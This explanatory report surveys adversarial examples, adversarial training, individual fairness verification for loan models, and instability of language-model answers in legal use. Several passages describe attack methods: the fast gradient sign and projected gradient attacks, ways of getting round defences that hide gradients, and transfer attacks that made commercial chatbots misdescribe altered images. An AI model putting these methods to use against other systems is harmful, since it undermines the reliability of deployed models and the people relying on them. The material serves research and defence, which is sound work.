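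### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the best-known explanation of why small input changes can flip a model's output. It starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. A fixed formula converts the total, called a logit, into a probability. A logit of −1 gives a probability of 27%, 0 gives 50% and 1 gives 73%.

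Suppose the classifier has 1,000 features and the average absolute weight is 0.02. An attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. On average, each change lowers the logit by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, but all 1,000 together lower it by 2. A logit of 1 becomes −1, and the probability falls from 73% to 27%. In general, a change of ε in each of n features with average absolute weight m can move the logit by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of features even if ε stays the same.

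Random changes of the same size have much less effect because their contributions mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute value and each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the logit typically shifts by about 0.06 and the probability by roughly one percentage point. The worst-case change shifts the logit about 32 times as much.

A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves almost linearly around any given input, because developers choose components that make training easy. That suggested a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

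x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, and the gradient ∇ₓL describes how the loss changes with a small increase in each input number. The attack uses only the sign of each change, and moves every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

One such step is often enough to flip the output. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate of a simple linear model that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

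The explanation is exact for linear models but at best approximate for neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the method. The attack can still succeed if the loss rises enough along that direction, even if the increase isn't linear.

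### Attacks that take many steps

The loss does not change linearly with the input, so a single large step can miss the most damaging perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps, usually between ten and a hundred, starting from a random point within the limit. At each step, it computes the gradient and moves each number slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If any number is then more than ε from its original value, the attack moves it back to the limit.

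In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured how a network's accuracy varied with the attack used on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 brightness steps (an ℓ∞ limit), a network they had trained to resist attacks was 56.1% accurate under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under twenty. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the name of the attack. The researchers also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Benchmarks now generally use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD.

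### Predictive patterns that people ignore

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that those weights are useful for predicting labels. Photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the correct label but mean nothing to people. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns to rely on any pattern that predicts the label, even one that a small perturbation can easily reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call these easily reversed patterns non-robust features.

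In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers trained a classifier on images that all seem mislabelled. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and perturbed it slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. They stored it with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, the new model should have learned nothing useful.

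On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new model reached 63.3% when the researchers had picked the false labels at random. Ordinary training gave 95.3%. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed false label (all dogs were labelled as cats, for example), so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

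This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, since models trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original model.

The experiment shows that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights and use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with features that people recognise.

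If the patterns do help prediction, a model that has to ignore them should lose some accuracy on ordinary images. The results of training models to resist attack are consistent with this.

### Training against the attacker

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each one:

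min over θ of (1/N) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, developers run PGD on each batch of training images, then adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered images. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

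Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training requires a large network and a strong attack to generate the training examples. Networks trained on fast gradient sign examples with a large ε learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. On CIFAR-10, their large network was 95.2% accurate after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images and 45.8% accurate under the strongest attack they tried.

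Many competing defences reported better figures that later proved wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, which stops PGD without removing the adversarial examples. A defence might, for instance, pass each image through a filter that rounds its pixel values. A tiny change to the image then has either no effect or a sudden one, so the gradient gives no usable direction.

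Athalye and colleagues got around such a filter by running it normally, then computing the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. Where a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other. With the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was still 47%. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as a single-step attack succeeding more often than a many-step one, or an attack still failing on some images when it may change them without limit.

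More computing power has raised robust accuracy only slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They projected that accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised chips then available.

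Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and the team concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original label. For about two fifths of those 727, most of the human raters chose the same label as the network. Three raters from one team are a weak basis for an exact figure, but the result suggests that the assumption Tramèr and colleagues tested on digits also fails for some photographs, at a limit of only 8/255.

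### The accuracy cost of robustness

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy, alongside robust accuracy. They rarely report how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It compares each model with the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained model that has the same architecture, or a similar one if Bunzel found no exact match, and with the best ordinarily trained model on record.

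| Test set and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to matched architecture | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

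The gap to the matched architecture is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often use newer designs. The row for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the most reliable because all 30 models there have an exact match. For 94 models on the other test sets, Bunzel used a related architecture instead. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 gap most, from 17.5 points to 14.0. The baselines come from other publications and software libraries, whose developers may have trained their models differently, so part of each gap could be due to other differences in training.

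The newest models in the collection are from 2024. By then, making a model robust reduced its clean accuracy less than it had before. The most robust ImageNet model, from 2024, had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy, both well above the averages.

Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. On the average ImageNet figures, the matched ordinary model classifies about 81.6% of unaltered images correctly. If it fails on every attacked image, the robust model gives more correct answers overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. A developer could choose the robust model at a lower attack rate if mistakes under attack do more harm than other mistakes, as they would at a border checkpoint.

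### Robust models and human judgement

Adversarial training removes some of a model's dependence on patterns that people ignore. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models also sort images much as people do, using four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a race car. The search produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and each image was shown to ten of them, who chose between the two labels.

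Each classifier matched people's choices on its own set of contested images between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply unreadable.

The agreement rates near 50% are less bad than they sound, because two classifiers that always give opposite answers must average 50% between them, whatever people choose. But the rates do show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. The researchers also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

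The images came from a search for disagreement, so the gap on everyday photographs is probably smaller. The result is still consistent with adversarial training, which requires a model's output to stay constant within a small distance of each training image but does not constrain it for images further away.

### Multimodal models

Most of the evidence above comes from classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but commercial chatbots that accept images have the same weakness. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for these models because the companies do not release the weights. Attackers instead craft a perturbation using models they can inspect and rely on it to work on the chatbot too.

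*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows slightly altered images submitted through the ordinary web pages of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, as the attackers intended. In another case, they described a pizza in terms of elephants and their habitat. These selected examples show that the attack can work, but not how often. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tests a similar attack on 24 models, including 10 leading commercial ones, and reports a higher average success rate than earlier methods.

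Attack success rates vary widely between products. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists results for a 2023 image attack that succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE. All three models are now obsolete, and the figures are weak evidence of how vulnerable their successors are.

### Changes that nobody planned

Critics of this research can point out that a perturbation in which thousands of numbers all move in the most damaging direction will almost never arise by accident. The example with 1,000 features supports this point, since random changes moved the probability by about one percentage point, while the worst-case change moved it by 46.

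A perturbation on a real object has to keep fooling the model as angle, distance and lighting change, which takes deliberate design. Athalye and co-authors 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints. Athalye later worked with other colleagues to apply the averaging technique from that project against randomised defences.

A model that withstands tiny random noise can still fail under ordinary changes that are larger and easier to notice. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models without using gradients. They added random colour changes, geometric masks and unrelated objects, and used existing image sets with blur, bad weather or an unusual artistic style. Averaged over these changes, conventionally trained models misclassified 34.3% of the images they had first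 classified correctly, compared with 10.3% for the best model, DINOv2-G. Six people who labelled masked images stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest masks, although they had only ten classes to choose from.

In these tests, models ten times larger had failure rates about 13 percentage points lower, and models trained on ten times more data had rates about 3 points lower. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap. Training on masked images helped a model handle new mask shapes but not new colours.

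*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that models that combine images and text are also highly sensitive to changes in an image's geometry or resolution, which can happen whenever software resizes a picture. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews a benchmark of 14 kinds of image damage that found only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy and its robustness, so buyers cannot rely on accuracy scores to choose a robust model.

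The critics' argument is also weaker for models with few inputs. If all the weights are the same size, the worst-case input change shifts the output √n times as far as a typical random change of the same size, where n is the number of features. That factor is about 32 for 1,000 features but only about 3 for the ten or so entries on a short loan form. An accidental error on such a form can therefore shift the output about a third as far as a deliberate change would.

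## Near-identical people who get different decisions

Two loan applicants can have almost the same income, debts and credit history and still get opposite decisions. Group fairness measures can miss this because they compare totals for whole groups. Individual fairness instead requires that people who are similar for the purpose of the decision get similar outputs. This requirement is mathematically close to robustness against small input changes, so researchers have adapted methods from one problem to the other.

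### Distances between people and between outputs

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the standard definition. It uses a distance d(x, y) between two people, which is small if they are similar for the task, and a distance D between the model's outputs for them. A model M is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Dwork and colleagues allow the model to decide partly at random, so its output M(x) is a set of probabilities. For a lender that either approves or refuses, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

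A fixed decision threshold breaks this rule. An applicant just above it has an approval chance of 1 and an applicant just below it has a chance of 0, so the distance between their outputs is 1 even if the applicants are almost identical. The lender could instead let the chance of approval rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.75 to 1 at a score of 0.85. Applicants who score 0.803 and 0.798 would then have chances of 53% and 48%. But the lender would sometimes refuse a stronger applicant and approve a weaker one, and two people with identical records could get different results by luck.

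A model that gives everyone the same chance also satisfies the definition, but it is useless to the lender. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the model with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem, but there is one constraint for every pair of people, which means about 50 million constraints for 10,000 applicants.

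### Group fairness and counterfactual fairness

A lender could approve 60% of each group but pick the strongest applicants from group A and the weakest from group B. This would achieve statistical parity while rejecting the best applicants in group B. Dwork and colleagues list this practice among the abuses their definition prevents. Group statistics can also hide discrimination against both groups. If a model wrongly favours 100 men over otherwise identical women and 100 other women over otherwise identical men, the totals for men and women may be equal.

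Individual fairness does not guarantee equal approval rates either. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees them only if the two groups are close under the chosen distance, meaning that members of one could be matched with members of the other at a small average distance. If people in group B have smaller savings and the distance accounts for savings, an individually fair lender may approve fewer of them.

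Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. A swap test, which changes only the protected attribute in the person's record, can't establish this because the attribute may influence other features, as gender does in a loan example in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025). Suppose employers pay men 5,000 more than equally qualified women. For a woman who earns 50,000, the swap test compares her with a man who earns 50,000, while the counterfactual test compares her with a man who earns 55,000. A lender that ignores gender and approves everyone who earns more than 52,000 therefore passes the swap test but fails the counterfactual test.

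Kusner and colleagues' method needs a causal model, which specifies how each feature depends on other features and on unobserved background factors. A program infers the background factors from a person's record, changes the protected attribute, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively. In the simplest version, preference for red is x = a + u, where a is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, and u is aggressiveness. An insurer that bases its price on x overcharges that group, even though it never uses race directly. An insurer that uses x − a recovers u, so its price is counterfactually fair. But this price fails the swap test, because it changes when a changes and x is held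 fixed. The price based on x alone passes the swap test but is not counterfactually fair.

The counterfactual test is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination, but it is harder to carry out because nobody can observe what a particular woman would have earned as a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also objects that someone first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Most software for checking individual fairness therefore uses the swap test, sometimes allowing small differences in other features.

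### The same form as robustness

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, gave every feature i its own tolerance εᵢ. A classifier f is individually fair if

f(x) = f(x′) for every valid pair x, x′ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i.

If all the tolerances are equal, this is robustness under an ℓ∞ limit. For fairness, the tolerance is unlimited for the protected attribute and zero or small for the other features.

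Ordinary robustness to small perturbations does not ensure fairness. If a lender codes group membership as 0 or 1, a perturbation of at most 0.1 cannot change an applicant's group. Robustness research also mostly concerns local robustness, which covers only inputs close to the ones tested, but fairness has to hold globally because everyone who might apply is owed fair treatment. A lender that had checked its first 10,000 applicants could not be certain that it would treat the next one fairly.

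A local guarantee can still be useful to the person it covers. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) describes a system that gives each applicant a certificate. For each possible value of the protected attribute, an algorithm calculates how far the other features can move before the decision might change, and the certificate states the smallest of these distances. A cryptographic proof lets the applicant check the certificate without seeing the lender's model. On a German credit dataset, generating the proof took 1.17 minutes on average.

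### Near-twins of a loan applicant

Suppose a lender adds up weighted features and approves everyone with a total above zero. Belonging to group B lowers the total by 0.3, and each thousand of annual income adds 0.04. The lender's regulator regards two applicants as similar if their incomes differ by at most 5 thousand and they otherwise differ only in group membership. An income difference of 5 thousand changes the total by 0.2 and group membership changes it by 0.3, so the totals of two similar applicants can differ by up to 0.5.

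An applicant from group A with an income of 40 has a total of 0.45 and gets the loan, while a near-twin from group B with an income of 35 has a total of −0.05 and does not. Any approved applicant from group A whose total is less than 0.5 above the threshold can have a near-twin with the opposite decision, as can any refused applicant from group B whose total is less than 0.5 below it. For approved members of group B and refused members of group A, changing group moves the total away from the threshold, so only those within 0.2 of it can have such a near-twin.

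The near-twin must also be an applicant who could exist. Someone who earns 3 has no near-twin who earns 5 less, because that income would be negative. If the protected attribute is age, a 60-year-old with 35 years of credit history has no near-twin aged 20.

If the lender ignores group membership, the 0.3 disappears but the 0.2 remains. Only giving income a weight of zero would remove it completely. If applicants who earn 40 and 45 must get the same decision, and so must those who earn 45 and 50, and so on, then everyone who is otherwise alike must get the same decision whatever they earn. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) makes the general point that such a tolerance makes counterexamples inevitable whenever decisions depend on a continuous feature.

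They use Athavale and colleagues' definition, which ignores inputs on which the model's confidence is below a chosen level. If the lender's total is a logit, a total of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence of about 62%. With a cut-off of 63%, this lender would pass, but only because the definition leaves out the applicants near the threshold, who are the only ones with near-twins on the other side.

### Testing with pairs

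The simplest check is to copy an applicant's record, change the protected attribute, and compare the two decisions. Zhang and Sun (2025) did this in *Correct-By-Construction* for ordinarily trained neural networks on six public datasets. The table shows how often the prediction changed.

| Prediction | Attribute changed | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Age, race or gender | 3% to 4% |
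| Reoffending | Race | 10% |
| Credit risk | Age or gender | 12% to 13% |
| Response to bank marketing | Age | 16% |
| Patient mortality | Gender | 36% |
| Passing the bar exam | Gender | 74% |

The bar exam figure is so high for a model with 84% accuracy that it may partly reflect how the data were coded. The mortality figure is harder to judge on fairness, since sex can be medically relevant.

A language model that reads a whole application may have no separate field for race or sex, so a tester has to change a cue such as the applicant's name. But a name can also suggest age, religion or social class, so the cause of any difference is less certain. The model's answers also vary at random. If it approves a borderline applicant half the time, two runs of the same application will give different decisions half the time. To reliably detect a difference of three percentage points in approval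 rates between two names, a tester would need roughly 4,400 answers for each name.

Failing to find an unfair pair proves little about a model, even though a single such pair proves that it is unfair, and the same is true of adversarial examples. John and colleagues ran a random testing program on six credit models, with 50,000 samples for each. It found no unfair pairs, although their own method found one in each of two models. The German credit data they used have 20 features, which allow more than 435 trillion possible applicants. If one applicant in a million belonged to an unfair pair, 50,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of missing them all.

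### Searching every possible applicant

Verification replaces sampling with a mathematical search for a pair of people that breaks the rule. A program writes the model as a set of equations and makes two copies, one for each person. It then adds the conditions that both people are valid inputs, that their protected attributes differ, that their other features are equal or within the tolerance, and that the two copies give different decisions. A solver looks for values that satisfy the equations and all of these conditions. If it finds some, they form a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the model is fair under this rule for every valid input. If time runs out first, the result is undecided.

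This search is manageable for a linear model. In most of the neural networks researchers have checked this way, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so there are two cases per neuron. A network with 100 neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10³⁰.

Biswas and Rajan (2022) found in *Fairify* that a standard solver could settle the question for only one of 25 networks in 30 hours. Their program divides the possible inputs into as many as 16,000 regions. Within a small region, many neurons always output zero, so the program can remove them without changing any decision. If the problem is still too hard, the program also removes neurons that almost always output zero. Any proof then applies to the reduced network, which the developer would have to use in place of the original.

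*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) avoids most of the exact solving. It calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every person in a region. If the ranges for both copies are entirely above the threshold, or both entirely below it, the region contains no unfair pair. Otherwise the program divides the region and tries again.

A tiny hiring network illustrates this. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and between 0 and 5 years of experience, so there are 30 possible pairs of a woman and a man who are otherwise identical. The ranges for all 30 pairs together are too wide to show whether the woman and man in each pair get the same decision. When the program separates scores of 4 and 5 from the rest, it can prove that they do in the 12 pairs with those scores. After a second division, it can prove the same for the six pairs with a score of 3. The remaining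 12 pairs include a counterexample in which both people have a score of 1 and three years of experience, but the woman gets a positive decision and the man a negative one.

Robustness verifiers are not a substitute for fairness verifiers. If a developer expanded the allowed perturbation to cover every possible applicant, the verifier would have to prove that everyone gets the same decision. Kim and colleagues also gave a leading robustness verifier a merged network containing two copies of the original. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

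### What the verifiers found

| Study | Models | Time per model or test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues | 24 linear and kernel classifiers | 0.1 seconds to 78 minutes | 10 unfair, 10 proved fair, 4 undecided |
| Biswas and Rajan | 25 neural networks with 10 to 318 neurons | Limit of 30 minutes, then an hour for the hardest | 22 unfair, 3 undecided, none proved fair |
| Kim and colleagues | 32 neural networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons | 0.01 seconds to 8 minutes | All unfair; 19% to 99.8% of possible inputs proved fair |
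| Zhao and colleagues | Ensembles of 50 decision trees | Under 0.1 seconds to 9 minutes | Exact share of unfair inputs in all 25 tests |

"Unfair" here means that the verifier found at least one counterexample, so the label can apply to very different models. For one credit network, Biswas and Rajan proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found a counterexample in each of the other two. Kim and colleagues' program proved that 99.65% of the possible inputs to that network were fair, but only 19% of those to one of the income networks. The program left most of the other inputs to the income network undecided, so the true share of fair inputs could be much higher.

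Speed also improved. Biswas and Rajan could not settle one of their credit networks in an hour, but Kim and colleagues found nine counterexamples in 1.24 seconds.

Tree ensembles are easier to verify exactly. Each decision tree splits the inputs at fixed values, such as an income of 30, so an ensemble divides all possible applicants into a finite number of boxes and gives everyone in a box the same score. Zhao and colleagues compare pairs of boxes instead of pairs of people. Their method gave an exact answer in all 25 tests, 20 for fairness and five for robustness, and took 131 seconds on average. Three versions of a general method based on repeated splitting each finished between five and nine of the tests within ten minutes. These results are relevant to lenders because tree ensembles often outperform neural networks on tables of personal data.

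All these percentages are shares of possible inputs, not of real applicants. A model could be unfair only to people who are unlikely ever to apply, such as the 89-year-old working 59 hours a week in Biswas and Rajan's printed counterexample. It could also be fair for 99% of possible inputs while most of its real applicants fall in the remaining 1%. A lender would therefore need to check the kinds of inputs its applicants have. Biswas and Rajan's program allows this, for example by restricting the search to people with a particular level of education.

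### Building fairness in

A developer can guarantee that a model passes the strict swap test by leaving out the protected attribute. Setting the attribute to zero throughout the training data is less reliable. John and colleagues did this for half of their models. All four linear classifiers trained this way were fair, whereas all four trained normally were unfair, and test accuracy differed by at most two percentage points. But two of the four zeroed classifiers that score people by their similarity to training examples were still unfair. A nonzero value presumably made a real applicant less similar to every training example.

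Zhang and Sun keep the attribute as an input but replace it at random during training, so that the network cannot learn to depend on it. They begin with an untrained network that gives nearly the same output to everybody. The Fairify program proved six such networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes each. Zhang and Sun then argue mathematically that their training method preserves this fairness.

After training, changing the protected attribute altered none of the predictions on the test data. Accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower on average than with ordinary training, although for reoffending it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the income data took only 2% longer. The guarantee is weaker than the verification results suggest, because Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on the networks before training. Their central theorem concerns the expected effect of a training step, so an actual step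 could have a different effect. They also did not compare their method with leaving out the attribute, which would give the same guarantee with less computation.

### How robustness can affect groups unequally

Making a model more robust can change how its mistakes are distributed between groups. Suppose two groups have the same accuracy, but 10% of group A and 30% of group B score within 0.5 of the threshold. An attacker who can shift any score by 0.5 could change up to 10% of the decisions in group A and 30% in group B. Adversarial training pushes scores away from the threshold. Where this causes mistakes, group B is likely to lose more accuracy because more of its members are close to the threshold.

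Results for fairness training give some indication of how unevenly accuracy can fall. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) train a model to give the same decision to everyone in a small region around each person, which is a form of robustness training. When Zhang and Sun tested this method, accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points on the reoffending data but by no more than one point on any other dataset. Zhang and Sun also looked at 98 people in the income data whom their own method misclassified and other methods did not. All 98 earned more than $50,000, so these extra mistakes were all in one class. Neither result measures whether adversarial training widens the gap between protected groups. To find out, a developer would have to compare each group's accuracy before and after training.

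### Who decides which people are similar

A model can pass every swap test, which changes only the applicant's group, and still discriminate through proxies. For example, a lender that refuses everyone from one postcode gives an applicant the same decision whichever group is listed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) notes that study time and previous health care can also depend on protected attributes.

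The original definition can handle proxies if the distance is chosen well. If the distance treats two applicants with equal ability to repay as close even when they live in different postcodes, the definition requires a lender to treat them similarly. Most verifiers instead use a much simpler distance, in which only the protected attribute can vary freely. Their proofs are easier to obtain partly because the proofs cover a weaker form of fairness.

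Dwork and colleagues describe finding a suitable measure of distance between people as one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could set the measure, and argue that it should be public and open to revision. Machine learning could help estimate distances within a group, but comparisons between groups may need human judgement. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the same question about what "similar" means and discusses Ilvento's proposal to consult a human arbiter.

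Ruoss and colleagues have the regulator write a readable rule, such as one that counts two people as similar if their categorical features all match, except for race, and their numerical features differ by no more than a set amount. Such a rule is easy to inspect and debate, but it can be crude. With an income tolerance of 5,000, it counts incomes of 10,000 and 15,000 as similar, just as it does 150,000 and 155,000, although the first difference matters far more to someone repaying a loan.

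Dwork and colleagues give credit scores as an example of a measure of similarity that lenders already use. But Blattner and Nelson found that these scores can be less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, so two people with the same score may differ in their ability to repay. A lender that measured similarity by credit score could prove its model individually fair and still treat equally reliable borrowers differently because their scores differ.

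## Answers that change with wording, repetition or retraining

A model can give a person different answers even when the facts of their case haven't changed. Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether her insurance covers a broken satnav. The answer may change if she asks "Am I not covered?" instead of "Am I covered?" (sensitivity to rewording), if she sends the same question again (run-to-run variation), or if the company has replaced its model with another that is just as accurate. The last change is an effect of predictive multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people.

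A model can give consistent answers when a question is repeated but change them when the question is presented differently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested language models as graders that pick the better of two answers. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when the researchers repeated a question exactly, but it reversed 36.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers.

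### Where the variation comes from

A language model, the type of model behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token based on all the text so far, so rewording a question changes the scores. Language models are trained mainly to predict text, which does not require them to give the same answer to two questions with the same meaning. A model that favours particular words, such as "yes", may therefore contradict itself by answering "yes" to both "Is John covered?" and "Is John not covered?"

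Run-to-run variation arises because the software usually picks the next token at random. It converts the scores zᵢ into probabilities with a setting T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

If "yes" scores 1.0, "no" scores 0.6 and every other token scores far lower, "yes" has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

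The same question should then always produce the same answer, but with commercial models it often doesn't. One likely reason is rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest that the order may vary with the server that handles a request and how busy it is, though they could not check this because the companies keep the details secret. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. Every later token then depends on the changed text, so a long legal analysis may end with the opposite conclusion.

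Users cannot always set the temperature to 0. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its o1 model at 1, and *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a temperature setting.

Predictive multiplicity results from underspecification, the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found in their genetic scores. Many models fit the same data about equally well, so retraining a loan classifier can change its decision about an applicant.

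### Two judges' opinions and a legal debate

American courts often interpret a word in a law or contract by its "ordinary meaning", which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. Judges have traditionally relied on intuition and dictionaries to find that meaning. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a case that raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. He discussed their replies in a concurring opinion, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He argued that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to online comments, and can therefore predict how people ordinarily use words.

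He did the same later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, which concerned whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" them. This time he noticed that the models gave subtly different answers to the same question. Techdirt quotes him as saying the variation "initially spooked me", although he came to see it as unremarkable. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) describes Newsom's theory that the similarities between the answers might reveal a "common core" of meaning. The theory is plausible when the answers differ only in phrasing, but it is less helpful when half of them are "covered" and half are "not covered".

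The law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argued that language models could help courts read contracts. Critics replied that nobody could check the results. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) describe a reliability gap, because the published results are brittle and often arbitrary, and an epistemic gap, because the methods may not measure what their supporters think they do.

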